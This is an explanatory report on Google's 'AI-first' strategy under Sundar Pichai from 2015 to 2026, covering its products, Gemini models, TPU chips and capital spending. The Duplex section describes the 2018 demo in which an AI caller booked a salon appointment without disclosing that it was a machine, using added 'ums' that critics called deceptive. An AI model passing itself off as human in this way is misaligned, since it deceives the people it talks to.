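# Sundar Pichai's AI-first strategy at Google and Alphabet, 2015 to 2026

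## What did Pichai mean by "AI-first", and what did Google do about it before ChatGPT?

Sundar Pichai joined Google in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015, when the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin reorganised the business under a holding company, Alphabet. He has run both companies since December 2019. In April 2016 he told investors that computing would move from "mobile first" to "AI first". He meant that companies would build products around machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer), as they had built them around the mobile phone in the previous decade. He has organised Google around that claim ever since, including after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and during the spending race that followed.

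A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and produce code. A TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. Capital expenditure is money a company spends on lasting assets, in Google's case mainly servers and data centres.

### A forecast about computing

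On Alphabet's first-quarter earnings call on 21 April 2016, the last analyst in the queue asked Pichai where he spent his time, and where Google was pushing innovation forward instead of adapting to the market. According to Alphabet's *Q1 2016 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), he named Search, which he wanted to turn into an assistant, then machine learning, then the future of computing. He thought that "in the long run" computing would go "from a mobile first to an AI first world", with Google at the forefront.

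TechRadar's *Beyond smartphones* (2016) noted that Pichai gave no details of what an AI-first world would look like, and guessed that it would involve chatbots. CIO's *Google's CEO just called the next wave in computing* took him to mean that phones would stay but the breakthroughs would come from AI. Mobile World Live (2016) pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar claim for Facebook a week earlier.

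The argument appeared on 28 April in the Google founders' annual letter to stockholders, most of which Page gave to his new chief executive. Pichai (2016), in *This year's Founders' Letter*, wrote that 300 million people were online in 1998, nearly all of them at a desk. Processors and sensors then became small and cheap enough to put the computer in a pocket, and by 2016 about 3 billion people were online. Screens were spreading to cars and wrists. The next step, he wrote, was for "the very concept of the 'device' to fade away". The computer, whatever its shape, would be an assistant that helps a person through the day. It would have to know the person's situation, since someone driving wants different help from someone in the living room.

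AI was only one of the letter's six themes, which 9to5Google's *Google focusing on search, AI, and more in Founders' Letter* (2016) lists as search, AI, content, computing platforms, enterprise and access for everyone. Pichai put the AI-first sentence under computing platforms, after Android and virtual reality, rather than under AI. This suggests that he thought of it mainly as a forecast about what would come after the phone. In October, in *A personal Google, just for you*, Pichai (2016) expected the shift to take "the next 10 years".

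Inside Google, the phrase also had a more practical meaning. Lewis-Kraus (2016) explained in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times Magazine report, that Google would increasingly build its products with machine learning instead of conventional programming. Google could change how its engineers worked in this way without waiting for the device to fade away.

### What he inherited

Google had been working this way for years before Pichai took charge. In 2011 Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who was consulting for the company, told the senior engineer Jeff Dean about an internal experiment with neural networks. Dean gave it a fifth of his working time, the neuroscientist Greg Corrado joined, and the project became Google Brain. By 2016, Lewis-Kraus writes, Brain's methods had made speech recognition on Android almost as good as human transcription. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind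 in 2014. *Google Search Will Be Your Next Brain*, a January 2015 Slashdot item submitted by the technology journalist Steven Levy, gives the price as $400 million and describes Google as already "all-in" on deep learning. Google had also begun the TPU project before Pichai's appointment, but didn't announce the chip until May 2016.

In October 2015, Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* carried Corrado's description of RankBrain, a machine-learning system that helps to order search results. Within a few months of its launch, RankBrain had become the third most important of the hundreds of signals that decide the ranking. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rise of the machines* reported that Pichai, on an earnings call that same month, called machine learning a way "by which we're rethinking everything we're doing". He had therefore announced the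 main idea of AI-first half a year before he began using the term.

### The keynotes, 2016 to 2022

Pichai opens Google I/O, the company's conference for developers, which is held most years in May, and Google publishes a written version of what he said. Of the six texts from 2016 to 2022, only Google's *Making AI work for everyone* (2017) uses "AI-first". In it, Pichai described the shift he had forecast as already happening: "We are now witnessing a new shift in computing". The year before, Pichai (2016), in *I/O*, had spoken of "a seminal moment". In 2018, in Google's *Solving problems with AI for everyone*, he warned that the company could not be "wide-eyed about what we create". Pichai (2019), in *At I/O '19*, had a new slogan, "a more helpful Google for everyone", which Google (2021) repeated. Pichai (2022) spoke of "knowledge and computing". Google planned to move the 2020 conference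 online, then cancelled it when California went into lockdown, as ITPro reported in *Google cans I/O 2020 following Californian lockdown* (2020).

| Keynote | Main AI announcements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2016 | Google Assistant; the Google Home speaker; the messaging app Allo | Pichai |
| 17 May 2017 | Google.ai; AutoML; second-generation TPUs; Google Lens | Google |
| 8 May 2018 | Duplex; Smart Compose in Gmail; a rebuilt Google News | Google |
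| 7 May 2019 | Duplex on the Web; a faster Assistant that runs on the phone | Pichai |
| 2020 | Cancelled | ITPro |
| 18 May 2021 | The language model LaMDA; MUM, a model for Search; fourth-generation TPUs | Google |
| 11 May 2022 | LaMDA 2; the AI Test Kitchen app; the language model PaLM | Pichai |

The Assistant put the ideas in the founders' letter into a product. Pichai described it as "an ongoing two-way dialogue" that would follow the user across devices, letting them ask for a film, buy the tickets and find a restaurant nearby in a single conversation. Google was also partly catching up with competitors. SiliconANGLE's *At I/O, Google promises virtual assistant, home voice hub* (2016) judged that Google led in machine learning and search but faced hard competition in messaging and home automation, and Amazon's Echo speaker was already on sale. Google put the Assistant into Allo, then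 into the Home speaker and its own Pixel phone that autumn. By May 2017 it was on 100 million devices, a small number compared with the 2 billion Android devices then in use every month.

In 2017 the emphasis moved to the tools and hardware used to build AI. Google.ai brought the company's AI work together and aimed to make tools and research available to outsiders. Its AutoML project used neural networks to design other neural networks. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) explained that machine-learning experts were scarce and Pichai hoped software could do part of their job. He thought that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers might design networks for their own needs, which only a few people with doctorates could do at the time. AnandTech's *The Google I/O 2017 Keynote Live Blog* (2017) reported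 that Google also wanted "AI-first datacenters" built around the TPU, which it would now rent to cloud customers as well.

### Duplex and the question of disclosure

In the best-remembered demonstration of the period, in 2018, Pichai played the audience a recording of the Assistant telephoning a hair salon and booking an appointment. It spoke with "ums" and pauses, and the receptionist apparently took it for a person. The Assistant used a technology called Duplex, which Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex*. Speech recognition turns the other person's words into text. A neural network uses that text, features of the sound, the conversation so far and the details of the booking to produce a reply, which a speech synthesiser voices. Duplex worked only in narrow domains for which Google had trained it thoroughly, and it signalled to a human operator when a call became too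 complicated. Google added the hesitations deliberately to cover moments when the system was still processing, and in its user studies they made the conversation sound more familiar.

The developers in the audience cheered, but Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and frequent critic of technology companies, called the demonstration "horrifying". Montgomery's *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* quotes her complaints that the system did not say it was a machine and that it added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line.

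Google had not decided how Duplex should present itself to the people it called. Leviathan and Matias had written that transparency mattered and that the company would experiment with the right approach. According to Bloomberg's *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018), staff were still debating how human Duplex should sound. Scott Huffman, an executive on the Assistant team, suggested that it could introduce itself, but opposed a robotic voice because he thought people would hang up. The designer Ryan Germick said, "We don't want to pretend to be a human." Within days the company told reporters that it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" (quoted in Fortune, 2018) and that the conference had seen only an early demo. Montgomery asked what the disclosure would consist of, and Google declined to elaborate.

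*How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, in Scientific American, described trials in which, by August, the caller began by saying that it was the Google Assistant, phoning on behalf of a client. The businesses had agreed to take part, and human operators took over about one call in five. Google kept the "ums" because, Huffman said, a plainly digital voice had led to many hang-ups and unfinished bookings. Google had therefore addressed Tufekci's first complaint, about disclosure, but not the second, about the hesitations. The hesitations deceive far less than they did on stage once the receptionist knows what is calling, so disclosure seems to have largely settled the dispute. But Google made that change after the outcry, and Pichai had chosen to present a version that didn't identify itself.

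### Machine learning inside older products

Most users encountered AI-first in services they already used, and Google Translate is the clearest case. Launched in 2006, it had more than 500 million monthly users, but its quality had nearly stopped improving. Google Brain rebuilt it on neural networks in nine months, and in November 2016 Google switched much of the traffic between English and eight other languages to the new system. Lewis-Kraus reports that the overnight improvement roughly equaled all the gains the old system had made in its lifetime. At the launch in London, Pichai showed a line of Borges translated by both systems. The old translation began "One is not what is for what he writes", while the new one read "You are not what you write, but what you have read". In 2022 Google added 24 languages using a method that needs no translated examples of a language, which let Translate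 support languages like Quechua that have little bilingual text online.

In Google Photos, by contrast, machine learning was part of the appeal from the beginning. Users could search for "hugs" and find pictures of people hugging, without having labelled anything. Pichai reported more than 100 million monthly users in the 2016 letter, and a year later Silicon Republic's *8 things we learned from Google I/O 2017* (2017) put the figure at 500 million. Google launched Photos in May 2015, though, before he became chief executive.

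In 2018, Gmail introduced Smart Compose, which suggests the next phrase as a person writes an email. It was a modest step from Smart Reply, which offered short ready-made answers and was already in Google's Inbox app when Pichai first spoke of an AI-first world. Most of the AI that Google shipped in these years was similar. It was useful but easy to overlook, and it spread quickly because Google added it to products people already used.

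### A new course, or a name for the old one?

There is a strong case that AI-first was a label for work already under way, since Brain, DeepMind, the TPU and RankBrain all came before it. Even the Translate project began with researchers at Brain, whom Lewis-Kraus credits with pushing for it. Alphabet's first-quarter accounts, presented on the April 2016 call just before Pichai coined the slogan, also show no surge in spending on AI. Capital expenditure was $2.4 billion. Ruth Porat, the finance chief, talked about using machines efficiently and said Google was hiring most in cloud and apps.

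Machine learning did spread further through the company under Pichai. By June 2016 John Giannandrea, the head of machine learning, was also running Search, as Boing Boing (2016) noted from an article by Levy. Giving him the core product was a clear signal to Google's engineers. According to 9to5Google's summary of the same article, Dean estimated that about a tenth of the company's 25,000 developers were proficient in machine learning, and he wished all of them were. Google's most intensive course took 18 engineers a year. FactorDaily's *If data is the new oil* later reported that 18,000 employees had received some training, compared with about 1,000 who had the skills in 2012. Having some training is not the same as being proficient, so the two articles' figures are not directly comparable, but training on that scale indicates that "AI-first" was more than a slogan. On this evidence, Pichai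 inherited the direction and extended it across the company.

The assistant that the letter had promised was much further off. In 2019, Duplex on the Web could book rental cars and cinema tickets. Google already had the components for something more general. Google's *Understanding the world through language* recounts that the company's researchers developed the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017. LaMDA, which Pichai presented in 2021, could talk about any topic, while Duplex could handle only bookings and opening hours. Google did not release LaMDA to the public at first. In his May 2022 keynote, Pichai said that thousands of employees had tried it and that outsiders would get limited access through AI Test Kitchen, whose demos he described as "quick sketches" and not products. He also showed PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable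 numbers inside a network), which wrote code and explained jokes. He ended the keynote with augmented reality, which he called "a new frontier of computing".

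## How did Google answer ChatGPT, and how far has Gemini come?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six months after Pichai presented LaMDA's public demos as quick sketches. ChatGPT used the same Transformer design as Google's models, and anyone could try it for free. It also answered the kinds of questions people usually typed into Google, but without the page of links where Google sells advertisements.

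In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had moved teams from other work to AI products. In March 2023, Pichai said on the newspaper's podcast Hard Fork that he had not issued a code red himself, though others might have used the words in emails. Google did begin to release products much faster.

On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that a telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on 8 February, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The error probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's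 technology the day before, and Google's event in Paris that morning offered little new. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain in March, despite objections from some staff.

### One lab instead of two

Pichai had inherited two AI labs. Google Brain belonged to Google's research division under Jeff Dean, while DeepMind was a separate company within Alphabet, led from London by its co-founder Demis Hassabis. On 20 April 2023 he merged them into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai.

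Before the merger, Brain and DeepMind each trained their own large language models, and each needed a share of the same scarce chips. Brain's researchers worked on PaLM, and DeepMind's worked on Gopher and Chinchilla. After the merger, a single leadership chose what to train and could use both labs' computing power to train it. They chose Gemini, which is Latin for "twins" and refers to the two labs.

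Control of releases shifted to DeepMind more slowly. The Bard team stayed on the product side of the company, so Hassabis supplied the model and other executives decided how to release it. In April 2024 Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams from Google's research division to DeepMind, and that October he moved the chatbot's team too. Search, Android and the Workspace office software stayed under their own executives.

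Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use and Nano for phones. It had trained the model on text, images, audio and video together, and reported that Ultra beat the best published results on 30 of 32 academic tests. On these results, Google had roughly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 a year after ChatGPT's release. But users couldn't try Ultra until February 2024, and until then Bard used the weaker Pro. Google also admitted that it had used still images and written prompts to make a demonstration video in which Gemini seemed to chat about what it was seeing. In February 2024 Google renamed Bard Gemini, and later that month it paused the app's generation of pictures of people after a series of historically inaccurate ones.

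### I/O from 2023 to 2026

The emphasis in Google's yearly keynotes moved from chatbots to Search and then to agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps.

| Keynote | Models | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | PaLM 2; first mention of Gemini, then in training | Bard in 180 countries; a trial of AI answers in Search |
| 14 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash; the video model Veo | AI Overviews in the United States; Project Astra, a prototype assistant |
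| 20 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think; Veo 3 | AI Mode for everyone in the United States; the film-making tool Flow |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Gemini Omni Flash | Gemini Spark; Antigravity 2.0; a single AI Search |

In the *I/O 2026* keynote, Pichai (2026) said the company had turned to AI-first ten years earlier. He described Omni as a model that would eventually produce any kind of output from any kind of input, starting with video. Google put the first version, Omni Flash, into the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube Shorts the same day. Google's Antigravity platform lets developers direct groups of coding agents.

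Spark comes closest to the assistant described in the 2016 founders' letter. It is a personal agent that runs on Google's cloud computers, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) says that users choose whether to turn it on and that Google designed it to check with them before major actions. Google released Spark first to testers, then to American subscribers to its Ultra plan, and by July had begun to offer it abroad.

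### How Gemini entered Search and the other products

Google was careful with Search at first. Its 2023 trial, Search Generative Experience, reached only people who signed up. In May 2024 the company began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a model, above the ordinary results to the general public in the United States. It kept expanding them despite some absurd early errors, and by October they had reached more than 100 countries.

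AI Mode, which Google began testing in March 2025, works more like a chatbot. It breaks a question into several narrower ones, searches for all of them at once, and writes an answer from the results. The user can then ask a follow-up. Google opened it to all American users in May 2025 and expanded it globally that autumn. On the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that both features now used Gemini 3.

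At I/O 2026, Google connected AI Overviews and AI Mode. Someone who asks a question sees an AI Overview on the results page and can continue from it into AI Mode, with links in both. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as becoming one product. Users therefore no longer have to choose between a search engine and a chatbot, as they did when ChatGPT launched in 2022.

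On Android, Gemini has gradually replaced the Assistant that Pichai launched in 2016. Users could switch starting in February 2024, and Google planned to finish the transition on phones in 2025, then extended it into 2026. The small Nano model runs on the phone, and its first uses included summarising recordings. In Workspace, Google initially charged businesses $30 a month per user for AI help. In January 2025 it included Gemini in the standard business plans and raised their prices. By I/O 2026 Gmail had an AI Inbox that picks out tasks and drafts replies, and Google had promised a version of Docs that would turn rambling speech into a document.

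### The dispute with publishers

Publishers complain that an answer at the top of the page takes away the reader's reason to visit the site that supplied the information. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, called AI Mode "the definition of theft" in May 2025. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google that September. It argued that publishers had no real way to refuse, because they had to let Google use their articles in AI summaries to appear in Search. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into similar complaints in December.

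The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google called the method flawed, and the comparison does have a weakness, because searches that trigger a summary differ from other searches and some of them might have produced fewer clicks anyway. Still, the gap is large and in the expected direction.

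Google has replied with total figures. Liz Reid, the head of Search, wrote in August 2025 that clicks from Search to websites were roughly stable year to year. On the October 2025 earnings call, Pichai cited billions of clicks to sites every day, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that billions of clicks a week come through AI features and repeated that AI Mode increases total queries.

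Both sides' numbers could be right. If people ask more questions while total clicks stay level, each question leads to fewer visits. News sites could also be losing visits while the total stays stable, since Reid acknowledged that some traffic was moving to forums, videos and podcasts. Google's totals don't separate news publishers from other sites, so they don't refute the publishers' complaint, but they are evidence against the broader claim that AI answers have already eliminated the traffic Google sends to the web.

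### What the usage figures count

Alphabet reports two main measures of Gemini's use. Rijo (2026) compiled most of the series below in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, and the May figures come from Pichai's keynote.

| Reported | Monthly users of the Gemini app | Tokens a minute through the model APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 results | 650 million | 7 billion |
| Q4 2025 results | over 750 million | over 10 billion |
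| Q1 2026 results | not stated | 16 billion |
| I/O, May 2026 | over 900 million | about 19 billion |
| Q2 2026 results (July) | 950 million | about 22 billion |
| Q3 2026 results (October) | over 1 billion | nearly 32 billion |

The first measure counts people who used the chatbot at least once in a month. It excludes people who encounter Gemini only in Search, where AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. AI Overviews appear whether or not people want them, so their total reflects Google's reach more than people's preferences. Alphabet's October documents gave no daily user figure for the app and no number of paying subscribers. Rijo adds that free accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the app's lightest model, since 9 October.

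Rijo cites estimates from Comscore, an outside firm that measures audiences, that Gemini's share of American prompts across seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore didn't disclose the size of its panels, but a shift that big is unlikely to be noise.

A token is the unit of text that a model processes or generates, often part of a word, and an API is the connection through which other companies' software calls the model. Pichai (2025) described the figure of 7 billion as direct API use by customers, so it measures demand from developers and businesses and excludes Google's own products. In May Pichai said that Google as a whole processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year before. At 19 billion a minute, the APIs would process about 820 trillion tokens a month, or roughly a quarter of that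 total. Most of the rest presumably comes from Search, the app and Google's internal tools. Token counts also tend to overstate growth in useful work, because newer models often generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### From Gemini 3 to the summer of 2026

Successive versions of Gemini narrowed OpenAI's lead during 2024 and 2025, and Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI in November 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals and pushed OpenAI to declare a code red of its own. Pichai called the model "a major milestone" on the *Q4 earnings call*.

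Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon put Google behind again. In April 2026, as Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster.

At I/O in May, Pichai presented Gemini 3.5 Flash as comparable to the best models and much faster. He said the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow "next month". Google missed that date and another in mid-July. On 21 July it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and other small models instead, and on the earnings call the next day analysts asked what had gone wrong. Pichai maintained that Google was still at the frontier in many respects, but conceded that "coding and agentic coding" needed to improve (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*).

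Pichai planned to catch up with Gemini 4. Developers first pre-train a base model on a vast body of data, then train it further to follow instructions, write code and use tools. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models* reported his view that Google needed a more capable base model before it could catch up. Southern (2026) interpreted the call the same way in *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*. Pichai said that pre-training for Gemini 4 had already started and was Google's most ambitious run so far.

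Engineers at DeepMind gave Nolan a more critical account. One said the problem began in the summer of 2025, when Google concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals worked on coding. That hurt Google because coding skill turned out to be useful well beyond programming, and Anthropic and OpenAI used their coding tools as the basis for agents that organise files or draft documents for ordinary office workers. These are anonymous recollections from people frustrated with their employer, but they fit Pichai's own concession.

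By August, outside tests showed the weakness. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's strongest released model, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. He also thought Google could do very well without the best model, since it owns the chips, the cloud and the applications. Anthropic and OpenAI depend far more on having the best model.

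### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He became responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams.

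Dean left the same day to start a research company, Discovery Loop, with Alphabet as a founding investor. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Oriol Vinyals was going with him and that Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news. Noam Shazeer had gone to OpenAI in June. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had shared the technical leadership of Gemini from 2024, so Google lost all three within about two months.

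Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and reduced DeepMind's independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research freedom. The memos support at least part of the engineers' account. Pichai had put Hassabis in charge of both labs in 2023, but now the person running Gemini answered to Pichai directly. That shift had begun earlier. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect in June 2025, a post that already answered to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while".

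### Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, and consumers could use it only on the paid Pro and Ultra plans. On 28 October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which was initially limited to a group of cybersecurity defenders. Pichai called Carbon Google's strongest frontier model, and Rijo reported that it topped one AI index.

Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. Pre-training for Gemini 4 was under way two weeks before Pichai announced the reorganisation, so the reorganisation can explain at most part of Carbon's success on that index.

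## What has Google spent on chips and data centres, and how is it paid for?

Google trains and runs Gemini mostly on TPUs, chips it designs itself. Alphabet's capital expenditure was about $10 billion in 2015. It plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, mostly on servers and data centres. Since the spring, its businesses have not brought in enough cash to cover the spending.

### The first TPU

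Google had discussed special chips since 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran almost free on spare machines in its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports the company's 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognise speech would force it to double its data centres. Engineers designed, built and installed a chip within 15 months, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU, the graphics processor most AI developers relied on.

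The chip did only inference, which means running a network that has already learned its task. Sato and Young (2017) explain in *An in-depth look at Google’s first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* that each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. For a whole layer of neurons, this amounts to multiplying matrices. An ordinary processor repeatedly fetches numbers from memory, does a little arithmetic and stores the result, and the fetching can use far more energy than the arithmetic.

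The TPU avoids most of this traffic with a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Inputs then enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above and passes the new sum down. Finished totals come out at the bottom. The chip reads each input from memory once for use in 256 cells, and it doesn't store the partial sums in memory along the way. Engineers call this a systolic array because the data moves in waves, like blood pumped by a heart.

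The chip's grid has 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, and its clock ticks 700 million times a second, which gives a peak of about 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second. Engineers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the usual figure is 92 trillion operations a second. The cells handle 8-bit whole numbers, which need much smaller circuits than the more precise numbers used in training and are usually good enough for inference.

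Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks from Google's own services on the TPU, an Intel Haswell processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than the other two and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. Its speed advantage varied widely, and it was 71 times as fast as the Intel chip on one image network but only 1.2 times as fast on a network for sequences. Across the six networks, the TPU averaged 21 trillion operations a second, less than a quarter of its peak, mostly because its grid of arithmetic units sat idle waiting for weights from slow external memory. Google's engineers tested the chip on the work they had built it for, so the results show that it suited Google's needs but show much less about GPUs in general.

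### From a chip to a supercomputer

The main steps since then are as follows. A pod is a group of chips wired together to work on one job.

| Chip | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | Inference only |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | Training as well; much faster memory; pods of 256 chips |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | Liquid cooling; pods of 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | Optical switches between racks; pods of 4,096 |
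| TPU v5p | 2023 | Three times the memory per chip; pods of 8,960 |
| Trillium (v6) | 2024 | A design focused on inference |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | Faster low-precision arithmetic; pods of 9,216 |
| TPU 8t and 8i | 2026 | Separate chips for training (8t) and inference (8i) |

Google unveiled the first four generations and Trillium at I/O.

The second-generation TPU fixed the first one's worst weakness by raising memory bandwidth from 34 to 700 gigabytes a second. With version 4, Google began to connect racks through switches that steer light with tiny mirrors. If a rack fails, the operators can route around it and bring in another. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Ironwood pod, which can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 blocks of 64 chips in reserve.

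Google was able to keep the TPU's basic design and enlarge it, although sceptics had warned that such a specialised chip would go out of date as neural networks changed. Google's data centres ran no Transformers in 2016, and by 2026 Transformers made up 74% of the work on its training TPUs. But Transformers, like the earlier networks, consist largely of matrix multiplications, so the design still suited them. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that peak performance per pod rose 3,600-fold from version 2 to Ironwood. That figure counts Ironwood's speed in a less precise number format. In the same format as version 2, the increase is roughly 1,800-fold.

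Google had previously made cheaper and more powerful variants within a generation, but for the eighth it made one chip for training and another for inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this as an acknowledgment that the two jobs need different hardware. Training spreads a fixed job over thousands of chips, while inference has to answer a waiting user, so it depends more on how quickly the chip can read the model's weights. The inference chip, the 8i, has 384 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, compared with Ironwood's 128. In simulations reported in *Coco* (2026), which presents an AI assistant for chip designers, the extra memory helped only models with fewer than 64 "experts" (sub-networks that a model uses selectively), and only when they had to answer within two seconds.

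### Supplying rivals

Google started renting TPUs to cloud customers after the 2017 conference, but for years it was by far the largest user of its own chips. This changed most clearly on 23 October 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs under an agreement it valued at tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic expected the agreement to provide more than a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026.

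Anthropic's Claude competes directly with Gemini, so Pichai was supplying chips to a rival. The deal still makes sense if Google earns more from a chip that a customer uses than it loses to the added competition, and large orders help to spread the cost of designing each generation. It is harder to justify when chips are scarce, because a TPU that serves Anthropic can't train Gemini. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so it also gains from its stake if Claude does well.

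By 2026 Google was also selling complete TPU systems. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet called these sales "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth" in the third quarter. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. The company did not explain the increase, but systems awaiting delivery are one likely explanation.

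### Capital expenditure since 2015

Alphabet's annual reports give the following figures for purchases of property and equipment, which also include offices.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $9.9 billion | 13% |
| 2016 | $10.2 billion | 11% |
| 2017 | $13.2 billion | 12% |
| 2018 | $25.1 billion | 18% |
| 2019 | $23.5 billion | 15% |
| 2020 | $22.3 billion | 12% |
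| 2021 | $24.6 billion | 10% |
| 2022 | $31.5 billion | 11% |
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | 10% |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | 15% |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | 23% |
| January to September 2026 | $132.0 billion | 37% |

For most of the AI-first period, spending grew roughly in line with revenue. Apart from a jump in 2018, its share of revenue showed no lasting rise until 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Pichai's slogan had changed what Google's engineers worked on long before then.

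Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast twice during the year. In February it expected to spend $175–185 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, about double the 2025 total. It raised the range to $180–190 billion in April and $195–205 billion in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). It spent $44.9 billion in the second quarter and $51.4 billion in the third. To reach the bottom of the July range, it has to spend another $63 billion in the fourth quarter.

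Reports differ on what Alphabet has said about capital expenditure in 2027. Gerut (2026), in Fortune's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, writes that it "is expected" to rise to $300 billion, but doesn't say who expects this. Wheatley (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*, attributes a plan to exceed that sum to Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief. But EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) reports that Ashkenazi forecast a significant increase without giving a figure, and promised details with the fourth-quarter results. Ruth Porat, now Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, had used similar words two weeks earlier, also without a figure. The $300 billion is therefore probably an analysts' estimate, not company guidance.

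### How a purchase reaches the accounts

In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet's capital expenditure was $24.0 billion, equal to 23% of its revenue of $102.3 billion. A year later, capital expenditure had more than doubled to $51.4 billion while revenue had grown by a quarter to $127.6 billion, which raised the share to 40%.

Most of that $51.4 billion did not reduce the quarter's profit. A company pays for a server at once but deducts the cost from profit in instalments, called depreciation, over the server's expected life. Ashkenazi said about 60% of capital expenditure went to servers in the third quarter of 2025, according to Infinity Compliance's *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’*. If the share was the same a year later, Alphabet bought about $31 billion of servers between July and September 2026. It spreads the cost of a server over six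 years, so those purchases would reduce its profit by about $5 billion a year until 2032.

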